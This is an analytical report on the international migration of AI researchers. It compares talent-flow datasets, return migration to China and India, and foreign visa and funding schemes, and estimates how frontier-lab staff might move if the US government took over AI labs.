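The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a US research group. MacroPolo sampled researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. It recorded where each person had studied and where they worked, and used the country of their first degree as their country of origin. The first edition covered 675 people with papers at the 2019 conference, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for 2022.

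| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

The US share of top-tier researchers fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, probably without a mass departure. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, an increase of 87%. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, there were 187 top-tier researchers in 2022 for every 100 in 2019. The number in the United States would then have risen from 59 to about 79 (0.42 × 187), and the number in China from 11 to about 52. On that assumption, both countries gained researchers, but China gained them much faster, mostly by training and employing its own.

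The tracker also can't show who moved between the two dates, because it compares two separate groups of authors. Other evidence suggests that most foreign researchers stayed. MacroPolo found that the vast majority of non-Americans who completed a PhD in the United States stayed there to work. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* reports that 87% of the leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still at a US institution in September 2022.

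These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers in the second sample submitted their papers before ChatGPT came out, when frontier labs were much smaller and Chinese labs were further behind.

### Fewer people moved in 2025

*Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, tracks 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree up to the end of 2025. About 3.3 million of them moved to another country in 2025, down from 3.7 million in 2024. Among those who moved, the number of AI workers fell by 12% to 315,000, and the number of PhD holders in any subject fell by 19% to 164,000.

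In three of BCG's four categories, the United States increased its share of the people who moved, despite tighter immigration policy. In the fourth, AI, BCG says the country lost share, which means that the number of AI workers moving there fell by a little more than the worldwide 12%.

BCG also publishes a "retention ratio", which divides arrivals by departures. Saudi Arabia had the highest ratio of any major destination, with 2.6 skilled people arriving for each one who left. The ratio doesn't measure how many newcomers stay, because a country could reach 2.6 even if most of them left within a few years, as long as enough new ones kept arriving.

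### The 89% fall

The most widely repeated figure about AI migration comes from *Research and Development* (2026), a web summary of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Fortune repeated this as a fall in AI scholars moving to the country, but added that more were still entering than leaving.

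The chart beneath Stanford's headline shows net flow, so the 89% fall is in arrivals minus departures, not arrivals alone. The data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) come from Zeki, the firm that also tracked where people went after leaving Google DeepMind. The US net flow of top AI authors and inventors peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. The report doesn't give the values for 2017 or 2024, but its percentages imply about 236 and 130. The net flow was therefore higher in 2022 than in 2017, and nearly all of the fall came in the last three years.

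The chart plots 12-month rolling averages, so these figures are probably people per month. If so, the United States still gained about 312 top AI authors and inventors through migration in 2025, down from about 3,900 in 2022. It already had 220,520 of them, so migration increased their number by only 0.14% in 2025.

The Next Web (2026) garbled the claim further by reporting that 80% of the decline since 2017 had happened in the last year. On the implied figures, the net flow fell by 210 between 2017 and 2025, and about half of that fall (104) came in the last year.

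The series is also least reliable in its last year, because Zeki's data, like SignalFire's, depend on career profiles that people often update late. Until they do, Zeki counts them in their last known country of residence, according to Stanford HAI. If Zeki had so far recorded only half of the moves in each direction, the net flow would look half its true size. Later updates could therefore make the fall in 2025 look smaller.

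### Why a falling net flow isn't an exodus

Net flow can fall to zero even if no more people leave than before. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers arrive in a country one year and 880 leave, for a net gain of 120. The table shows two ways that gain could disappear the following year.

| | Arrivals | Departures | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 880 | +120 |
| Second year, if fewer arrive | 880 | 880 | 0 |
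| Second year, if more leave | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the middle row, a 12% fall in arrivals reduces the net flow to zero, so BCG's 12% and Stanford's 80% could both be right. BCG and Zeki track different people, so the example doesn't prove that the US fall came from arrivals alone. Stanford HAI doesn't publish arrivals and departures separately, so nobody can tell how much of the 89% came from people leaving.

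After a takeover, it would matter a great deal whether the net flow fell because fewer researchers arrived or because more left. Under citizens-only control, labs would have to stop hiring from abroad at once, but their existing foreign staff might take months to leave. The net flow could therefore turn negative before many people had emigrated, and newspapers would probably report it as a brain drain. Under one-lab control, recruits from Europe or India might turn down American offers for fear that the government would take over their lab next. In both cases the country would have fewer researchers than it otherwise would, but Chinese labs would not gain an American lab's secrets from people who had never worked there.

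### Which countries are gaining

The AI Index's second set of migration figures comes from LinkedIn, which counts people as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job. It counts a move when they change the location on their profile. Stanford HAI reports the net flow of AI talent per 10,000 LinkedIn members of any occupation. The table compares these figures with Zeki's net flows and with BCG's findings on skilled workers in general.

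| Country | Zeki net flow, 2025 | LinkedIn net flow per 10,000 members, 2025 | BCG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +26.0 | +1.22 | Gained share overall, lost share in AI |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | +1.04 | Lost share |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1 | +1.77 | Most arrivals per departure |
| United Arab Emirates | +2.6 | +4.40 | Gained share |
| Spain | +2.6 | +0.23 | Gained share |
| Germany | −2.4 | +0.17 | Rose to third for PhD holders |
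| Australia | −1.8 | +1.79 | Lost share |
| Canada | −7.1 | +1.23 | Lost share |

All three sources show the Gulf states and Spain attracting people. They also show the United States still gaining more AI workers than it loses, but the size of the gain differs. About 0.88% of American LinkedIn members, or 88 in every 10,000, count as AI talent, so LinkedIn's net gain of 1.22 per 10,000 members adds about 1.4% to that group in a year, ten times the rate in Zeki's data. LinkedIn's figure is itself uncertain, because a second chart in the same chapter puts the US net flow at 0.92.

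Britain's seemingly contradictory results can both be true. BCG measures each country's share of everyone who moves, so Britain's share can fall relative to the United Arab Emirates' even if more AI researchers move to Britain than leave it.

Canada is harder to explain, since Zeki and LinkedIn both measure net flow, but LinkedIn shows a gain and Zeki a loss. The most likely reason is that they count different people. Canada may be attracting many engineers with AI skills while losing people from the smaller group who publish research and build new models. Australia, Germany and Singapore show the same pattern. Most of a lab's researchers belong to that smaller group, so Zeki's figures are probably the better guide to their movements.

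The Gulf figures stop at the end of 2025, before the war on Iran, and BCG writes that it is too early to know how the conflict will affect them. An American researcher choosing between London and Abu Dhabi in late 2026 might weigh the two cities differently from one who chose a year earlier.

### How closely these groups resemble lab staff

None of these sources were designed to measure frontier-lab researchers. BCG counts anyone with at least one skill from a list that includes data science, Apache Hadoop (software for storing and processing large data sets) and high-performance computing. Its count therefore includes bank data analysts as well as people who train frontier models. It may also miss some of the most relevant people, because well-known researchers whom employers contact directly have little reason to list their skills on a public profile.

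Conference authors are closer in ability, but labs now publish less of their work. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, yet industry produced only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A researcher who joined a lab in 2023 and stopped publishing could drop out of a conference sample without leaving the country. MacroPolo's method would therefore work less well today than in 2019, and would tend to understate the American share because so many leading labs are American.

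Zeki's group is the closest match because it includes people who contributed to data sets and new models as well as papers, but it is still far broader than the labs' staff. If Anthropic has about 2,000 technical staff working on models, they are less than 1% of Zeki's American total. Most of the rest work at universities and ordinary companies.

Even so, a large departure from one lab could show up in Zeki's data. If a quarter of those 2,000 people emigrated within a year, the 500 extra departures would be enough to turn a US net gain the size of 2025's into a net loss. But because profiles are slow to change, the fall might not appear until many months after the researchers left.

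Moves to China are the biggest gap in these counts. Zeki covers 21 countries, but not China. LinkedIn closed its last Chinese service in 2023, so someone who moved to Beijing would have less reason to keep a profile current. Fortune suggested that China's progress in AI may be contributing to the slowdown in talent entering the United States. That is possible, but it can't be tested with data that exclude China.

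### Where people leaving the United States might go

Net flows don't necessarily show where people leaving the United States go. India had the largest net loss in Zeki's data, at −16.9, and BCG found that about 357,000 skilled people left it in 2025 while 132,000 arrived. Yet India ranked among BCG's top three destinations for AI workers. The United States was one of the largest sources of people moving there, along with Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. BCG takes this as a sign that Indians were returning home.

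A country that has lost many researchers to the United States also has many citizens there who might go back. Canada's poor net flow could therefore make it a more likely destination after a takeover, since some of the Canadians who moved there would be among those leaving the United States. China may be the largest such case. MacroPolo found that people with first degrees from the United States or China made up 75% of top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2022, up from 58% in 2019. The other quarter had first degrees from elsewhere, including India, Canada and Europe.

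To forecast what share of researchers would go to each country if only US citizens could stay at the lab, one would therefore need to know how many people of each nationality would go home. Net flows don't show this, but a study that follows named people can, such as one that traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been working in the United States.

Americans have no other home country to return to, so present migration patterns are a more useful guide to where they would go. In Zeki's data, Britain had the largest net gain after the United States. It has 34,370 top AI authors and inventors, second to the United States among English-speaking countries. Germany has more, at 48,520, and BCG found that continental Europe was gaining ground among PhD holders. The numbers in the Gulf states are growing quickly but are still small, at 3,090 in the United Arab Emirates and 3,430 in Saudi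 Arabia.

A takeover might cause far more researchers to move than these counts show. If Zeki's figures are monthly, Britain had a net gain of about 62 people in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates about 31. Two hundred researchers leaving a single American lab could outnumber both gains combined. They might also go to a country that few researchers move to now.

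## Return migration to China and India

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up the 100 researchers from the first Global AI Talent Tracker's sample of 675 conference authors who had a first degree from China and were at US institutions in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. Net migration figures can't show how many Chinese researchers leave American institutions to go home.

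Of the 100, 13 left the United States over six years, and 10 of those 13 (77%) went to China. Scientists in other fields have behaved similarly. In 2021, 2,621 Chinese-origin scientists who had begun their careers in the United States left the country, and 67% of them went to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to the Korean journalist 이 in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*.

Ten departures per 100 people over six years is about 1.7% a year. At that rate, a lab with 300 Chinese-origin researchers would lose about five a year to China even without a takeover.

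### What the returnees did

Five of the ten became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took leadership jobs at large technology companies, and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He also did research at Google Brain and Meta, according to The Business Times' *归国者*. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which has since raised more than $1 billion. Many American start-ups now build products on its open Kimi models.

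Yang's return probably had a larger effect than one departure in a hundred suggests, because Moonshot now gives other researchers a reason to go back. Sheehan and Zhuang write that China had few jobs at the forefront of AI research five or ten years ago. Each successful founder adds an employer, which makes it easier for other researchers to return.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that returnees also bring unwritten knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that returning scientists help their local collaborators do better work. It also reports that between 2003 and 2022, top performers among US-based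 Chinese scientists became about three percentage points more likely to return than lower performers.

Returnees' importance is easy to exaggerate, though, because China can evidently build strong models without people trained abroad. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the DeepSeek model that surprised American labs in January 2025, held a foreign degree. A returnee from a frontier lab would matter most if they knew an unpublished method that Chinese labs hadn't worked out.

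### How far to trust the 87%

If these 100 people were a random sample of similar researchers, the true share returning to China over six years could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. All of them had published at the same conference, and 46 of the 87 who stayed were academics in 2025. More than half of the 41 at companies worked for seven of the largest US technology firms, but only some of them would have been doing frontier work.

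The period the study covers is a bigger problem than its sample. US companies kept hiring Chinese researchers throughout those six years, and many of the 87 moved from universities into the private sector. The study therefore shows how many people stay when they can have some of the best jobs in the field by staying. The pandemic may also have reduced returns, since the US and China both restricted travel in 2020, and in late 2025 the number of daily flights between them was still less than 30% of its pre-pandemic level.

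The Economist's figures look much less reassuring for the United States, because returning to China has probably become more common among recent graduates. Among Chinese authors at the NeurIPS conference who had earned graduate degrees abroad, the share back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. These are two different groups of authors, and they include people who went home straight after a doctorate in Britain or Singapore. The 2025 group also omits researchers at American labs who no longer publish, which would make the share of returnees look larger.

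### Why skilled migrants go home

Economists have long expected migrants to return as incomes at home catch up with incomes abroad. In *Catch-Up and Come Home*, Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026) tested this on software developers. They took ten snapshots between 2012 and 2026 of the locations developers listed on their public profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found 277,502 people who had lived in at least two countries. They treated each person's first recorded country as home, and counted 13,670 people who later went back there. Among those they could follow for five years, 8.8% had returned.

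For each developer, they measured how far the income gap had closed since the person left:

convergence = ln(home income ÷ host income) now − ln(home income ÷ host income) at departure

Varga and colleagues compared people who had made the same move, such as from India to the United States, in different years. Comparing countries would have been misleading, because India has grown quickly but few of its developers go back. They estimated a coefficient of 0.315 on convergence in income, measured as economic output per person adjusted for prices. If income in the home country rises from a fifth of the American level when a developer leaves to two-fifths ten years later, convergence is 0.69 (ln 2). The odds of going home in a given year are then about 24% higher than if the ratio had stayed the same (e^(0.315 × 0.69) ≈ 1.24).

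The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Some developers had already emigrated before the first snapshot, so the researchers also ran the model only on people whose names suggested they came from their listed home country. The coefficient rose to 0.42 with a loose name match and fell to 0.02 with the strictest one, although the strictest sample was small enough that its result could be due to chance.

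Economic growth brings people home slowly, even if the estimates are taken at face value. Varga and colleagues expect China's return rate to rise by about 7% between 2026 and 2035, and India's by about 12%. These are proportional increases on yearly rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, so each amounts to slightly more than one extra return a year per thousand developers abroad. A sudden wave of returns to either country would need another cause.

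The study also allows a comparison between countries of origin, which matters because a frontier lab employs people from many of them.

| Country of origin | Developers followed for five years | Share who had returned |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2,360 | 15.0% |
| South Korea | 495 | 12.5% |
| Canada | 2,463 | 12.4% |
| Taiwan | 497 | 8.7% |
| United Kingdom | 4,223 | 7.6% |
| China | 3,176 | 6.9% |
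| India | 6,819 | 4.6% |
| Iran | 651 | 4.3% |
| Russia | 2,273 | 3.6% |

Canadian developers were almost twice as likely to return home as Chinese developers, and nearly three times as likely as Indian developers. These figures cover returns from any country. They understate how many people return because people often forget to update their profiles, so the ranking is more useful than the rates themselves. Varga and colleagues cite an earlier study that used employment records and found that 38% of skilled migrants returned within a decade.

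Academics from India return more often than the table suggests. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed careers from the institutions that researchers listed on their papers, and found that 26.6% of those who started in India and then moved to a high-income country eventually returned. Much of the difference from the 4.6% figure arises because that figure covers five years and this one covers whole careers.

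The study also covers every academic field and leaves out anyone who published their first paper abroad, which may include Indians who went to California for a doctorate and then joined a frontier lab. The people in the study typically left India seven years after their first paper, when they already had colleagues and a reputation there. Someone who left at 22 would have fewer professional ties to return to, so 26.6% is probably too high for Indian staff at a frontier lab.

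### What China offers now

Chinese companies have recently hired senior people from the labs that a US takeover would affect. The table draws on accounts by 이 and The Business Times.

| Researcher | Previous US employer | New employer | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google, for 17 years | ByteDance, February 2025 | Head of basic research in its main AI team, reporting to the chief executive |
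| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, December 2025 | Chief AI scientist, running language models and computing infrastructure |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba, January 2026 | Researcher in its Tongyi lab |
| Tian Yonglong | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Tencent, July 2026 | In charge of models that combine images and text |

Three headhunters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 US-based researchers move to China in the previous 12 months, up from the low single digits a year earlier, according to SBS's *미국서 복귀하는 중국 AI 인재들…"보수도 실리콘밸리 뛰어넘어*. Other recruiters may have arranged more moves, and some researchers move without a recruiter. But headhunters benefit from the impression that many researchers are moving, and some of those they helped may not have come from frontier labs.

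Wu and Yao each got control of a research program as well as a salary. That control is what a researcher at a government-run lab would be most likely to lose, and American rivals can't always offer it to a newcomer. Zhu Song-Chun, who left the United States in 2020 after 28 years to found an AI institute in Beijing, told a friend that he went because China gave him resources he could never have had in America, not to help China win.

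Pay has become competitive too. The best-paid AI specialists in China now earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The Business Times reports that a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao about technical management jobs in China paying 2 to 3 million yuan. Headhunters say top Chinese packages are worth more than Silicon Valley ones after tax and living costs. Still, an Anthropic employee with the average holding of $44 million would need about 16 years at the top Chinese salary to earn as much again. Chinese pay is more likely to tempt researchers who joined a lab recently, especially if a takeover wiped out their unvested stock.

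The Chinese government has recruited scientists abroad since at least 2008, when it launched the Thousand Talents Plan. Local governments then added their own programs, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. One current scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing, The Economist reports. Those terms might attract a young academic but would mean little to most people at a frontier lab.

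China has had much less success recruiting people who aren't Chinese. It introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that it has difficulty attracting foreigners. Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* reports that in a sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, only 118 of the 4,174 who worked in China (under 3%) had a first degree from elsewhere.

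Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* found 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China. That implies that only about 40 people in the sample had American first degrees and worked in China, and some of them were probably Chinese citizens who had gone to college in the United States. An American, Canadian or Indian who resigned from a frontier lab would therefore be very unlikely to choose China.

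Suspicion in the United States gives Chinese researchers another reason to leave. "Caught in the Crossfire" reports that in a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists working there, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. Prosecutors brought several prominent cases against Chinese researchers, many of which later collapsed, and engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had searched their devices or those of people they knew. But 87 of the 100 researchers stayed anyway, so suspicion alone hasn't driven many out.

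### Chips, politics and permission to travel

A researcher who moved to China to continue frontier work would have fewer good chips. Sheehan and Zhuang say the US has a major advantage in access to cutting-edge chips. Chinese manufacturers now supply 41% of the AI chips sold in China, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, but researchers still have some trouble getting computing power. MiroMind, an AI company with a large Chinese staff, arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore so that some of its researchers could use computers there.

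The number of employers doing frontier work in China may also be shrinking. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to train large models from scratch. Researchers do move among them. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team in a year, and about 30 went to Tencent. If the US government took over every American frontier lab, China could therefore offer a choice of private employers at or near the frontier, which the United States no longer would.

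Those employers are private, but the Chinese government increasingly controls their staff. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that leading AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before traveling abroad. Officials chose founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country rather than their rank. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover.

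By September the Chinese government had begun applying the rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules that took effect on September 15 also let officials bar citizens from leaving the country. A ban can last for months or years if someone breaks China's export controls in a way that threatens its industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

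The Manus case shows how far the Chinese government will go to keep technology and staff. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese officials objected that Manus had taken 40 core technical staff and their data out of the country. They ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. Afterward, MiroMind's backer separated its Chinese and foreign operations and stopped them from sharing code.

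China's travel restrictions make it an odd refuge for anyone who left an American lab to escape state control. A Chinese citizen returning with recent knowledge of how a frontier lab trains its models would be an obvious candidate for the list of people who need permission to travel, and might not be able to leave again. Bloomberg suggests the rules could lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. Researchers already abroad could respond by staying there.

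The travel limits would matter less to someone whom the US government had shut out, because that person would be looking for work rather than escaping the state. Returnees who spoke to The Economist mentioned jobs, interesting opportunities and being near family, though some complained about fierce competition and long hours in China.

### Return under citizens-only control

The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The 483 included marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers could differ. At a lab with 2,000 researchers, 15% would be 300 people. Some of them would be US citizens, and others might keep their jobs if the rule exempted permanent residents. If 160 lost access to frontier work, about three of those 160 would have moved to China in an ordinary year, based on the 1.7% yearly rate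 from the Carnegie follow-up. The table shows how many might move in the first year of citizens-only control, under different assumptions.

| Share of the 160 who leave the United States | If half of them choose China | If three-quarters choose China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 12 |
| 30% | 24 | 36 |
| 60% | 48 | 72 |

The three-quarters figure is close to the 77% in the Carnegie follow-up. The one-half figure allows for other countries trying seriously to attract the researchers. The smallest number in the table is nearly three times the ordinary figure, and the largest is more than twice the number of moves that the three headhunters arranged in a year for the whole United States.

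Return migration could exceed its past rate, because that rate comes from people who could stay and do the same work. If the government restricted the lab to citizens, many researchers would lose the job that kept them in the United States, and those on temporary visas could soon lose the right to live there too. Once they had left, existing US rules on helping Chinese firms would do little to stop them from doing so. Chinese companies could also recruit whole groups of colleagues who had lost access at the same time.

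The rate of return could also fall below its past level. Most researchers still in the United States have already turned down chances to go back, and Varga and colleagues found that the odds of return fall by about 11% with each year abroad. Wu and Yao got to run large teams, but Chinese companies couldn't offer that to 70 people arriving at once. Security officials in Beijing might also distrust someone who had just left a lab under US government control. If the US government offered excluded staff green cards and well-paid work outside frontier AI, fewer might go home than in an ordinary year, particularly if they expected never to be allowed out of China again.

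Indian researchers would face the same exclusion but have less to go back to. No Indian institution appears among the top 30 in the Carnegie ranking, and Indian developers return less often than Chinese ones. But many Indians wait years for a green card, so even people with a house and children in California could lose their right to stay if they lost their job. A large share of Indian researchers might have to leave the United States, and those who wanted to keep doing frontier work would have more reason to look in a third country than in India.

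## What allied and other countries offer

Many governments want to recruit researchers leaving the United States. Several have set up funds to attract them, but most of that money pays for university science. A frontier researcher mainly needs a quick visa and an employer with plenty of computing power, and the visa is usually easier to get.

### Getting into Britain

The Global Talent visa is probably the best British route for a frontier researcher, because it doesn't tie the holder to one employer. It is for people who lead their field or may come to. According to Hindustan Times' *UK to expand research visa route to more than 100 companies*, officials usually decide applications from abroad within three weeks, holders can apply for permanent settlement after three or five years, and applicants pay £766 plus a health charge of £1,035 a year. Five years therefore cost one person about £5,900.

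Applicants who haven't won a major prize need an endorsement first. People in industry get one from Tech Nation, which assesses digital technology applicants for the government. There is no limit on how many people it can endorse, according to Mondaq's *AI Immigration Routes*. A researcher could get the endorsement and the visa before resigning from an American lab, which would matter more if the US government abolished its 60-day grace period.

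In August 2026 the UK government let more than 100 companies, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover, use a faster version of the Global Talent visa. Applicants on this track need a research grant worth at least £30,000 over at least two years, and must spend half their working time on it, according to Le360's *UK expands Global Talent visa*. This makes the track less useful to frontier lab researchers, who have salaries rather than grants. Bionow's *Global Talent Visa expanded to innovative research businesses* lists some of the companies as examples, and none of those is a frontier lab.

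Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026) reports that Britain issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, no more than before, despite the government's attention to the scheme. The total doesn't show how many went to AI researchers. In November 2026 the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, found that academics were the main users. It recommended recording which body endorsed each applicant and reviewing how many AI specialists use the visa, according to Lewis Silkin's *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026).

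The visa also attracts fewer extra people than the total number who use it. In the UK government's *Global Talent visa evaluation*, 43% of the holders surveyed said they would have come to Britain on another visa anyway. A third said they would have applied to another country, most often the United States or Canada. Canada is therefore Britain's most obvious competitor for people leaving an American lab.

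Start-ups can get more help from Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund. Each company it invests in gets ten free visas, with decisions within one working day, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) estimates that the free visas save between £3,000 and £14,000 a person. An early Anthropic employee might value the quick decision, though savings of that size would make little difference to them.

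Sovereign AI also offers start-ups up to a million hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip. That is enough to run about 114 chips for a year (1,000,000 ÷ 8,760). It would be enough for useful experiments, but a frontier lab with a million chips uses that much computing time in an hour.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada is spending more than $1 billion to recruit foreign scientists and bring Canadians home, according to *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad—and they aren't looking back* (Scoles, 2026). Work permits take about two weeks through Canada's Global Talent Stream, AlgeriaTech reports. These permits matter more to a frontier researcher than the research money, but they require a job offer from a Canadian employer. Canadian citizens don't need a permit.

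The number of AI researchers who have accepted Canada's offer is unknown. AlgeriaTech reports that applications from US scientists to Canadian institutions rose 41% in early 2025, but BCG found that Canada fell from the top three to seventh among destinations for skilled workers that year.

In most of the European Union, a non-European with a skilled job offer can apply for a Blue Card, a work and residence permit. France also has a "talent" permit, which can last four years. Scoles reports that European governments have sped up visas for scientists. EU citizens at American labs can work in any member state without a visa or permit.

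The EU's main recruitment campaign, Choose Europe for Science, started with €500 million in May 2025 and reached €1.85 billion on December 3, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU*. The European Commission counted 340 researchers backed by national and regional schemes that governments launched or strengthened in 2025 to attract people from abroad. Germany alone reports 503 recruits to a €602 million program it launched that year, according to Reuters' *Merz und von der Leyen werben um Spitzenforscher aus dem Ausland* (2026), so the two counts must use different definitions.

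### Applications for European Research Council grants

The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual scientists' projects in every field, and reports about American brain drain often cite its application figures. The ERC reported that 169 applicants for its 2026 Starting Grants, which go to early-career researchers, were based in the United States, up from 116 the year before. *The European Research Council has received almost 350 proposals from US-based scientists*, published by Science|Business, reports that US-based applications across the ERC's three main schemes rose from 158 to 347. Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to senior researchers, increased the most, from 23 to 114.

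Total applications for Starting Grants rose 22% in 2026, while those from the United States rose 46%, so growing demand for the grants explains only part of the US increase. The following year's 60% rise in total applications is harder to interpret because the council had widened eligibility, and a former member of an evaluation panel thought AI-written proposals were a major cause, according to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*.

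Of 283 applications, 29 won grants, or about one in ten. Nine US-based researchers won Advanced Grants, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants*, and 20 won Starting Grants, according to Times Higher Education's *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026). Some of the winners may be Europeans going home.

The rise in applications is weak evidence of what frontier-lab staff would do, because researchers at private labs have no federal grants to lose. *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes recent moves abroad largely to delayed or canceled federal grants and fears about future funding. Its main example is Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist who moved from California to Helsinki.

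The grants wouldn't suit most lab researchers either. Private organizations can host a winner, but the council expected its latest Starting Grant winners to work at universities and research centers. A Starting Grant is worth up to €1.5 million over five years, or €300,000 a year for a whole team. People moving to Europe can request up to €2 million more to set up a laboratory, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants*. Even the combined €3.5 million wouldn't buy much computing for frontier AI research.

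The process is also slow. The latest Starting Grant competition closed in October 2026 and winners will hear next summer, which is too long for a foreign researcher who has just lost a job at a US lab to wait. The budget covers only about one applicant in 20. The council has also created larger "Plus" grants, with €210 million for about 30 people, according to News.at's *Neue ERC-Förderschiene "Plus Grant" gestartet*. At around €7 million each, these are closer to what a small AI start-up might raise, but applications for the first round closed in September.

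### Whom the schemes have recruited

The table shows the main schemes that have announced recruits or grant winners. The French figures come from Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026), and the figures for Britain's Global Talent Fund come from the UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK, while Horizon Europe performance strengthens*.

| Scheme | Recruits or winners, all fields | Of whom from the United States |
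|---|---|---|
| Germany's Thousand Heads program | 503 | About 100 |
| ERC Starting Grants, 2026 | 421 | 20 |
| ERC Advanced Grants, 2025 | 319 | 9 |
| Choose France for Science | 46 | 41 |
| UK Global Talent Fund | 18 | At least 5 |
| UK Turing AI Global Fellowships | 3 | Unknown |

These schemes account for roughly 175 people from the United States, in fields from medicine to history. The French recruits were all academics. The ten people the UK government named in June 2026 all came from universities and study subjects such as fruit-fly brains and offshore wind farms. The £54 million fund that pays for them aims to attract 60 to 80 people in total, including the recruits' team members.

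Only the Turing AI Global Fellowships are specifically for AI researchers from abroad. UKRI (2026), Britain's national research funder, announced three of them in November. This is the table's only firm count of AI researchers.

Uptake has been low so far, but lab researchers might still accept a better offer after a takeover. Germany's program and Britain's Global Talent Fund began only in 2025, and the ERC's older grants pay for scientists' own projects in any field, not for jobs at AI companies. Britain also has a Global Talent Taskforce, which looks for elite researchers and helps them move. It reports directly to the prime minister and the chancellor, and the government doubled its resources in January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin. If Washington took over a lab, the taskforce could contact the lab's staff within a week.

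### Jobs at American-owned labs abroad

London has more frontier AI jobs than any other city in an allied country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and OpenAI has promised to make London its largest research hub outside the United States, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 200 staff in the city. OpenAI was planning an office for more than 500 people and Anthropic one for 800, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*. Together, these offices would give the two companies room for about 900 more people.

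If the US government took control of only one lab, other American labs' offices abroad would be attractive to researchers who left. A British researcher who left a government-run Anthropic in San Francisco could join DeepMind or OpenAI in London and continue frontier work, possibly with old colleagues. The researcher would have emigrated from the US but would still have an American employer.

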